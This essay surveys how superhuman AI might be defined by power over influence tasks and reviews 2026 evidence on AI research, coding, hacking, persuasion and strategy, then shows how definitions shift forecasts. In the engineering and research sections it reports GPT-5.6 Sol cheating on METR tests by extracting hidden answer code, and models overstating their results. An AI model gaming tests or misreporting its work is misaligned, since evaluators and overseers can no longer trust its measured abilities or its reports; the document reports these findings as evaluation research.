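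Carlsmith's approach also accounts for famous geniuses who never gained much power better than an IQ scale does. Vinding gives the example of the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly wanted to bomb the Soviet Union without delay. He doubts that putting von Neumann in charge would have been a good way to take over the world. If Vinding is right, mathematical ability is a poor guide to power, and a test meant to predict power should measure strategy and persuasion directly. Intelligence could still contribute to power. Readers of Patel's post asked whether ten more IQ points would make Trump more effective, and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president.

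### When skill is not enough

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing an AI by giving it $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn that into $1 million within a few months. Morris and colleagues discuss this as a possible definition of capable AI. The test comes close to measuring influence directly, but the result depends on the $100,000 as well as on the AI. The same system would probably do worse with $10, and could do nothing if no bank would let it open an account.

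Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody can cure cancer or stop ageing by reading everything ever written about them and thinking hard. Scientists need new experiments, and cells take days, months or years to respond. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, so someone still has to check them against reality.

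If a drug takes ten years to develop and seven of those are spent waiting for experiments, infinitely fast thinking would only cut the total to seven years. That limit holds only if the experiments stay the same. A better scientist might see that half of them were unnecessary, or run several at once. Kelly's argument is therefore evidence against instant breakthroughs but compatible with fast ones, and he accepts that AI will speed up science significantly, partly by narrowing down the most promising options.

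Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would drop the word "intelligence" and talk about capability and power instead. They use "power" to mean the ability to modify one's environment, an ability that humans have increased mainly through technology.

They also list reasons why a capable AI may have little effect at first. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades, because letting a car learn by crashing would kill people. Organisations rely on unwritten knowledge, which an AI can't learn by reading. Regulators restrict new medical devices. Even when a technology works and is legal, people have to reorganise around it. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work.

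Narayanan and Kapoor think there is little room to improve on people at some tasks. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained humans at forecasting elections, because chance plays a large part, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. There is also no room to improve at noughts and crosses, since people can already play it perfectly, as AI Impacts notes.

A small amount of room for improvement over the best humans can still be enough to win. Vinding cites an estimate that the best possible chess player would have a rating of about 3,600, roughly 700 points above Magnus Carlsen's record. He takes this to show that the best humans are fairly close to the limit, but Carlsen would score only about two points in a hundred games against such a player. In a contest between opponents, such as hacking or war, being slightly further from perfection can mean losing nearly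 every time, while in forecasting elections it might mean being slightly wrong a bit more often.

The limits also constrain some influence tasks much more than others. Developing a drug requires patients, laboratories and a regulator's approval, while stealing a password requires none of these. Narayanan and Kapoor's history of slow adoption is mostly about products that businesses choose to buy and governments allow, so it is weaker evidence about an AI that ignores the law or criminals who use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, although military strategy is on Carlsmith's list.

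Patel thinks political power depends above all on having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government he leads as legitimate. An AI that was better than Trump at every influence task would not have that authority on its first day, but people could give it some by putting it in charge of things. Patel expects companies run by AI to outcompete others in ordinary capitalist ways, which would give AI influence without any brilliant scheme. One of his readers adds that a single AI is already a kind of group, because it can copy itself and share memories between the copies.

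The distinction between capability and power affects what people should do about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep growing, so they would concentrate on stopping capable systems from gaining power. For example, a company can give an AI access only to the files and accounts it needs for its current job, and have auditors check how it uses them. They contrast this with the view that very capable systems will gain power anyway, so the priority should be getting the systems' goals right. Kalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, replies that profit and competition between the United States and China will push companies and governments past many of the obstacles. A company removes two of these obstacles when it lets its AI sign contracts and spend money.

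## How AI compares with people on these tasks

Carlsmith's examples of influence tasks fall into five kinds: scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and strategy. By December 2026, AI systems had beaten the best people at important parts of research and roughly matched elite specialists at parts of hacking. Most trials of persuasion compare AI with ordinary people, and strategy is hard to test.

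### Research

The most striking result is in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. The equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The proof shows that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

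OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of about 10,000 AI agents that reached the solution in 88 hours. Another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. If all the agents had run the whole time, their combined time would be 880,000 hours, or about 100 years. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) gives the cost as "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the text the agents produced on all the problems they attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. About $6.5 million of that is for Navier–Stokes.

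The system outperformed every mathematician who had worked on the problem, which is the hardest human standard available. It had some human help. OpenAI's staff chose the problems and asked some groups of agents for a proof and others for a disproof. When about 100 agents solved a related problem, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and passed useful ideas between groups.

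They had started after hearing a rumour about work by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Terence Tao reported that Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof in November that needs no outside force. People working with AI were therefore still competitive with AI working mostly alone.

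One famous success doesn't tell us how often AI succeeds. OpenAI had tried every open Millennium problem and a few others before concentrating on the most promising. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 problems chosen in advance. They are unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics, each with an answer that is easy to check and hard to guess. One required redoing a published calculation about five-dimensional black holes for four dimensions, which took an author of the original paper about a day.

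Working alone with web access, GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of $2.33. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but the specialists then found mistakes in their own solutions. Without web access, Astra still got 46, so it had apparently memorised much of the physics literature.

No person took the whole test, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of it. Astra is therefore far broader than any individual, and on each problem it roughly matched a world expert while being much faster and cheaper. Each agent had only one run. If the problems are treated as a random sample, a score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to nearly 100%.

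These were "turn-the-crank" problems, where a known method needs careful extension. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist reaches a well-defined calculation only late in a project, after building a theory and finding a good question about it. In their experience, agents propose dull problems and are bad at switching to an easier but equally interesting one when they get stuck. They have no numbers for this and accept that other physicists may have had different experiences.

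Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested these earlier stages in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a major conference.

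The agents did all the engineering without help, but the study's researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and they left over half of their model budget unspent. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts at the agents' request and raised many of the problems that the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats rather than redesigning the experiments.

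Two papers is a tiny sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred way of answering the question. Conference reviewing is inconsistent too. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second round of review. Still, bad luck is an unlikely explanation for such low scores from people who had spent months on the same questions, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

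Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) compared AI models' improvements with the improvement from a training method that people had recently invented. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the method, achieved 15% and 2% of that improvement after thousands of dollars of experiments, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

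This weakness may be shrinking. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR asked models to design new tests of AI. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. However, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

AI is therefore superhuman at solving some stated problems whose answers can be checked. There is less evidence that it is worse than good researchers at choosing questions and judging results, and most of that evidence comes from models that were no longer the best by December.

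### Engineering

Nearly all the evidence on engineering is about software. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Claude rewrote the program's roughly 535,000 lines in 11 days under Sumner's supervision. That is nearly 50,000 lines a day, more than any person could type.

That speed is superhuman, but translating a program suits AI unusually well because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do, and someone designing a new product has no such reference. This was also a single project with no control group, and Sumner knew the program well enough to notice when something was wrong.

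FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, is closer to ordinary work. It grades changes to software by whether the people who maintain the project would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November 2026, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. That leaves room for improvement, but a skilled programmer new to the project might do no better. Without scores for people on the same tasks, it is hard to tell whether AI or people are ahead.

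METR does use people's results, to express software ability in hours of human work. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals and AI agents attempt the same tasks. METR records how long the people take, then fits a curve to the AI's successes and failures. The curve has roughly this form:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a task takes a person, $h$ is the AI's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. An AI with a horizon of 16 hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 16 hours. If $\beta$ is 1, it should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person four hours. The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people.

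The professionals have about five years' experience on average, but they start each task without knowing the project. METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer, and warns that someone who already knew the project would be faster. A horizon also doesn't show whether the AI does better than these people, because METR averages the times of successful human attempts and leaves out the failed ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed human attempts into account raises the AI horizons by 28–47%.

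That analysis also found that plausible errors in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, while barely changing how fast horizons grow. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows that the time a task takes people is not an evenly spaced scale of its difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

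By 2026 the test was becoming too easy to measure the leading models. METR (2026) had expanded its set to 228 tasks in January, including 31 that took people eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of those 31. It regards any horizon estimate above 16 hours as unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's ability.

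METR (2026) also caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating by exploiting flaws in the tests more often than any public model it had evaluated the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon varied so much with how METR scored such attempts that METR did not consider any of the estimates robust.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence. According to Newsroom America, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models were weaker on work that called for judgement. In the same month, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

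For well-specified software tasks, the leading models are faster than skilled contractors and can finish work that would take a contractor days. These tests leave out much of engineering, such as work on bridges, engines and weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* shows the model working on a circuit board and a car transmission, but these demonstrations don't include a comparison with a good engineer.

### Hacking

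In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on the model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software, two skills an attacker needs.

Mythos Preview was a big advance in the second skill. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one score, using a method similar to its Capabilities Index, and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months. But that trend is based on other AI models, so it doesn't show how Mythos Preview compares with human hackers.

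Most comparisons with people come from organisations that used the model to secure their own software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of weakness. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that leading models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. These are the opinions of knowledgeable users rather than the results of measured contests, and the organisations were taking part in Anthropic's programme.

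It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding weaknesses. Across 21 large organisations, reports of serious weaknesses were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same weaknesses if anyone had paid for as much searching. Mythos Preview found one minor weakness in curl, a heavily tested program, and raised four false alarms.

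The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether AI models could carry out complete attacks on a simulated network. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The network was small and weakly defended, and nobody was monitoring it or responding to the attacks.

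A system that breaks into an undefended network three times in ten could do much worse against a bank's security team. It could also do much better if it makes thousands of attempts and needs only one to succeed. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the newer benchmarks in Epoch's review, so that benchmark can no longer measure how far ahead the best models are.

The best models are probably superhuman in speed and volume, and about as skilled as elite specialists. These tests don't show whether the models would beat a well-resourced team of attackers at getting into a defended system.

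### Persuasion

Persuasion is easier to study experimentally, because researchers can randomly assign people to a human or an AI. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people hold short online debates with either another person or GPT-4. When the model had basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and politics, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two differed. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage.

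Those human debaters had little reason to try hard. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) therefore paid human persuaders a bonus for success. Participants took a quiz while a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. Participants chose the suggested answer about 68% of the time when Claude was the persuader and 60% when a person was.

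The quiz takers earned money for correct answers, so those Claude persuaded to give wrong ones earned less. This is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't do much better than people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The stakes were tiny, though, and people are more careful with their savings than with a quiz bonus.

Both experiments used ordinary members of the public as persuaders. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts on polarized U.S. political issues* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 against experts in persuasion by showing almost 5,000 people messages written by one or the other. GPT-4 rivalled the experts overall and beat them on some issues, which is closer to parity than to superhuman skill.

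A larger experiment suggests that developers can make models more persuasive. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), another team led by Hackenburg had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 models about political issues. Extra training for persuasion raised a model's effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered much less, unlike in Salvi's study. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

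Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) tested AI persuasion on voters in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. This shift is small, but it is several times the effect earlier studies measured for campaign advertisements.

All of these participants were paid for their attention. Outside an experiment, a chatbot first has to get people to talk to it, and the other side can use chatbots too. But influence also depends on the number of conversations, and these trials measure the effect of only one. A canvasser might hold 20 conversations in a day while a chatbot could hold a million, so a chatbot no more persuasive than a good canvasser could have far more influence.

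The experiments, which used models that are now one or more generations old, support the claim that AI is more persuasive than most people in short text conversations. They didn't compare AI with the best negotiators, preachers or fraudsters, who work face to face and build trust over months.

### Strategy

Luck can make a good strategy fail or a bad one succeed, so researchers need many decisions to tell skill from chance. Forecasting tournaments provide them. They also measure the ability to predict what will probably happen, which strategists need, though strategists must also work out what to do about it.

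The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares the probabilities that models and people give for future events. It scores them by average squared error, so lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. In October 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, adjusted for difficulty. "Superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081. The model had already passed the general public, and the institute projected from the trend that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026. That projection had wide error bars, but the best models could well be at or near the level of the best human forecasters by now.

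Games also test how AI performs against opponents. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero entered an online league for Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances in private and often break them. Over 40 games against 82 people, it scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than once. Its opponents were keen amateurs playing a fast version of the game, though, and Diplomacy has fixed rules and only seven players.

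Business simulations show a similar pattern. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had models run a vending machine business for months of simulated time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried it made about $840. But every model had some runs that collapsed, for example because it misread a delivery date and never recovered, and a firm with occasional collapses like these would eventually go bankrupt.

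Anthropic and Backlund's company, Andon Labs, then let a later Claude model run a real shop in Anthropic's office. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money. Staff talked the model into discounts, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. In a second phase, newer models and better tools largely stopped the losses. The simulation had no customers who took advantage of the shopkeeper for fun, so it missed a weakness that appeared immediately in the real shop.

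Even a capable AI adviser may not make people more successful. Nicholas Otis and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave a random selection of 640 small-business owners in Kenya an AI mentor based on GPT-4. On average, the mentor made no difference to business performance. Owners who had been doing well improved by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. The results depended on which advice the owners chose to follow as well as on the quality of the advice.

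Military strategy is the hardest of these tasks to score. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed on particular actions. Because there was no war to win or lose, the comparison can't show whether the models would do better than the experts.

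None of these tests shows superhuman strategy, but almost all of them used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't rule it out for the newest models.

### From trials to use in the field

Programming is the easiest field in which to compare trials with everyday use, because companies have widely adopted AI for it and record almost everything programmers do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

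This evidence comes from real code in a real workplace, which a benchmark can't offer. But the order to double the number of code changes came at the same time as the AI, so it is hard to separate their effects. Developers can also meet such a target by splitting their work into smaller changes. The rate of reversals stayed steady, which suggests that the extra changes weren't obviously bad but doesn't show that anyone needed them.

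According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

Writing code is only part of the work of a release, which can explain much of the gap between gains in coding and gains in releases. Suppose it is 36% of the work, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The release then takes 64% + 36%/2.8, or about 77% of the original time, so the same team can make 30% more releases. AI could be superhuman at writing code and still increase releases by no more than this until it also sped up planning, reviewing and testing.

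Downloads measure influence better than lines of code do, but they depend on other people's attention, which AI doesn't increase. If every developer releases 30% more programs, users may divide the same attention among more programs. Attacks on computer networks aren't limited by other people's attention in this way.

AI companies' own records also show a gap between AI's performance on tests and at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons that forecasters extrapolate from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google report for real tasks inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

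Part of that difference may come from the extrapolation itself. But real tasks often depend on earlier conversations and unwritten preferences, which METR designs its tasks to avoid. Hong's finding that no leading model met the standard for Epoch AI's own employees is consistent with this explanation.

The best field evidence on research is from Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as before (likely range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI doing research probably caused most of the increase. This measures the effect on a whole organisation's progress, which is much closer to influence than any exam score, but outsiders can't check it properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most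 of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The Anthropic figure also measures people and AI working together, so it could be correct even if the AI couldn't run a research project alone. The failed papers in Kirgis and colleagues' test are therefore better evidence on whether AI meets Carlsmith's definition.

### An uneven profile inside the shorter list

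| Kind of task | Strongest result | Human comparator | Superhuman? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Navier–Stokes proof; 49 of 50 physics problems | All mathematicians; a world expert on each problem | Yes for some stated problems with checkable answers; not shown for choosing questions |
| Engineering | A program of 535,000 lines translated in 11 days | Skilled programmers | Yes in speed on well-specified software; little evidence on physical engineering |
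| Hacking | Whole attack completed on a simulated network; top marks on a benchmark | Elite security researchers, by users' judgement | Probably in speed and volume; about elite level in skill; unclear against active defenders |
| Persuasion | More persuasive than paid members of the public | The public; some experts | Better than most people in short text conversations; not shown against the best |
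| Strategy | Close to the best forecasters; top 10% in a Diplomacy league | Superforecasters; keen amateurs | Not shown |

Restricting the comparison to influence tasks excludes tasks involving buried nuts and electric fields, but AI performance is still uneven, both across the five kinds of task and within each. An agent can solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 90 years, while other agents from the same year can't tell that their own paper isn't worth publishing. Leading models also differ from each other. Lee found GPT-6 Astra ahead in maths but behind in software engineering.

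AI does best where a computer can quickly check whether an attempt has worked, as with a proof, a program or a break-in. It is weaker on work that is hard to grade this way, such as choosing a research direction or writing a business plan. A likely reason, given in Newsroom America's account of METR's update, is that developers train models by rewarding success, which is harder when success is vague or takes months to become clear. If so, this pattern reflects how developers train models more than any fixed limit on what the models can do, and better ways of grading such work could change it.

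No one has shown that any current system outperforms the best humans at all five kinds of task. A system could still meet Carlsmith's definition while being a poor strategist. Hacking is the kind of task most likely to be enough on its own, because an attacker doesn't need anyone's cooperation. The most useful missing evidence on hacking is a trial of an AI system against networks whose defenders are trying to stop it.

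## How the definition changes forecasts of superhuman AI

Two forecasters can expect the same AI systems in the same years and still disagree by a decade about when AI becomes superhuman. Suppose both expect AI to overtake the best humans at five influence tasks in these hypothetical years.

| Task | Year AI first beats the best humans |
|---|---|
| Hacking | 2026 |
| Research | 2028 |
| Engineering | 2029 |
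| Persuasion | 2031 |
| Political strategy | 2036 |

The forecast date for superhuman AI is 2026 if AI has to beat humans at at least one task, 2029 if it has to beat them at most tasks, and 2036 if it has to beat them at all tasks. Two forecasters who use different definitions can therefore give dates up to ten years apart even if they agree about how the technology will develop.

Adding a task to the list can also change the dates. If someone adds surgery, with a forecast date of 2045, "all tasks" moves to 2045 and "most tasks", which now means four of six, moves to 2031. "Any one task" stays at 2026. Adding tasks can never make the "all" date earlier or the "any" date later.

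Most forecasters give probabilities instead of single years. Suppose that for each of the five tasks, AI has a 50% chance of beating the best humans by 2030. If the tasks are independent, AI has a 97% chance of winning at one or more by then, a 50% chance of winning at three or more, and a 3% chance of winning at all five. If AI masters all five tasks at the same time, all three chances are 50% and the definition makes no difference. So the more closely AI's abilities rise together, the less the definition matters and the more useful a single scale becomes.

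### Every task or every job

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. It asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions were about what would be possible, not whether anyone would use the machines. The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance.

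| Survey | Researchers | Every task | Every job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

A job is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could also do every job. The forecast date for machines doing every job should therefore be no later than the date for every task, but in AI Impacts' 2023 survey it was 69 years later. AI Impacts chose at random who got which question, so a difference of opinion between the groups is unlikely to explain the gap.

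Earlier questions may explain part of the gap between the forecasts for every job and "every task." Before giving a date for every job, researchers considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named one they expected to be among the last that machines could do. That probably made them think of hard cases, while "every task" may have suggested a long list of small tasks. AI Impacts also got later dates when it asked for the chance by a given year than when it asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%.

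Researchers gave the latest of these answers when GPT-4 was one of the best models, so the answers are now mainly of historical interest. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel of more than 300 specialists who regularly answer new questions. Many of the questions are about specific events, which avoids having to define superhuman AI. The median specialist gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026.

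That is only one question, but it fits a wider pattern. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated that progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic. An 18-month record is weak evidence about a forecast for 2047, but this one is a reason to treat the experts' later dates with caution.

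### A typical person or an Einstein

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" to mean an artificial agent that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. Digg reported in November 2026 that he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. He has separately described "full AGI", which would also match the achievements of exceptional people, and expects it some years after minimal AGI.

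Demis Hassabis, Legg's co-founder, sets a higher standard. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities. Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein test", in which developers train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) reports that he expects AGI in 2028 or perhaps 2029.

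Almost nobody alive in 1911 could have passed the Einstein test, yet Hassabis's date is only a year or two after Legg's. This may be because both men expect AI to go from typical to exceptional ability very quickly, as Yudkowsky suggested with his drawing of the village idiot and Einstein. Or Hassabis may be more optimistic than Legg about how fast AI will improve. We can't tell which explanation is right from two people's forecasts when each uses a different definition.

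It is more informative when the same people forecast two milestones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give the group's November forecasts for these milestones:

- A superhuman AI researcher arrives when an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
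- Top-expert-dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks. The group also describes it as able to automate all white-collar work.

All of the forecasters expected AI to meet the first definition in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Their estimates of the chance that it would meet the second before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Their forecasts therefore support the claim that AI will probably be superhuman by the end of 2027 under the first definition, but leave it in doubt under the second.

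Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He also points out that some people use "timelines" to mean the year a system exists, others the year it affects the physical world, and others the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Even people who agree on a definition of superhuman AI could therefore be forecasting different events.

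### What forecasters extrapolate

The simplest forecasting method is to extend the trend in a single index. The record score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose from about 147 in April 2025 to about 158.5 in March 2026, or 13 points a year. At that rate, the record would have reached 174 in May 2027, but Claude Fable 5.2 reached it in November 2026.

Extending the index assumes that one number describes a model well and that its points are evenly spaced. People are not placed on the index, so someone also has to pick a score and argue that it means "superhuman".

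Whether AI progress appears to have sped up also depends on the measure. Epoch AI looked for a speed-up using four measures and found none in the one based on WeirdML, a programming test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers haven't been training models for such conditions, which could explain why progress on that measure stayed steady.

Forecasters can instead extrapolate METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time. It has a real unit, hours of human work, but a forecaster still needs to know how fast the horizon is growing and how long it must be to count as superhuman. METR originally estimated that it doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's update, gives a doubling time of about three and a half months for the newer models.

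Suppose the horizon is now 16 hours and AI will count as superhuman when the horizon reaches 2,000 hours, or one working year. The horizon would have to double seven times, which would take about four years at the old rate and about two at the new one.

Changing the target can matter nearly as much. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project was forecasting when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028.

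One reason was that he now thought AI would need to succeed at 80% of tasks that take one year, rather than three years. Cutting the task length to a third removes about 1.6 doublings. At his estimate of four months per doubling, that alone brings the date forward by about six months. He made the change because of how impressive he found Claude Opus 4.6, so it reflects his judgement about the target rather than a measurement of the trend.

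By August the group had decided that this method had "huge weaknesses". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree about how much the horizon's growth will speed up. The method also treats length as the main thing that makes a task hard, although a day of negotiating and a day of programming may be hard for AI in different ways.

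The group came to favour measuring how much faster AI makes software engineers. If they work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5, and the forecaster estimates how quickly that gain doubles. This method measures an effect on real work and doesn't require a scale of intelligence, but it covers only software engineering.

In November the group compared several methods of forecasting a superhuman AI researcher. "Research taste" here means skill at choosing which experiments to run.

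| What the forecasters used | Date |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| How much of Anthropic's research and development AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| How much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, matched to METR's estimate of current progress | February 2027 |

The dates for the same milestone differ by more than a year, partly because the forecasts use different measures and partly because only some of the methods allow AI to speed up its own development. Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's *Notes* describe a simpler model from February 2026, which Thomas Kwa used to predict 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. That is a different milestone, and Kwa made the forecast before much of the year's evidence came in.

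A forecaster who predicts a separate date for each task doesn't need a common scale. Combining those dates into one date, or one rate of progress, again requires weighting the tasks. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), the AI Futures Project checked how quickly its scenario was coming true. Averaging over categories of prediction, progress had been 58–66% as fast as in the scenario. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and taking their median gave 84%.

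At 65% of the scenario's pace, 12 months of its events take about 18 months, while at 84% they take about 14. Lifland and Kokotajlo give reasons for preferring the averages taken across categories, but others could reasonably choose differently. An update based on data up to July 2026 raised their estimate to about 75%.

### Does an intelligence explosion need a single scale?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that plotting I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" on a graph would require an ordering of intelligence. Machines could still design better machines even if no such ordering existed.

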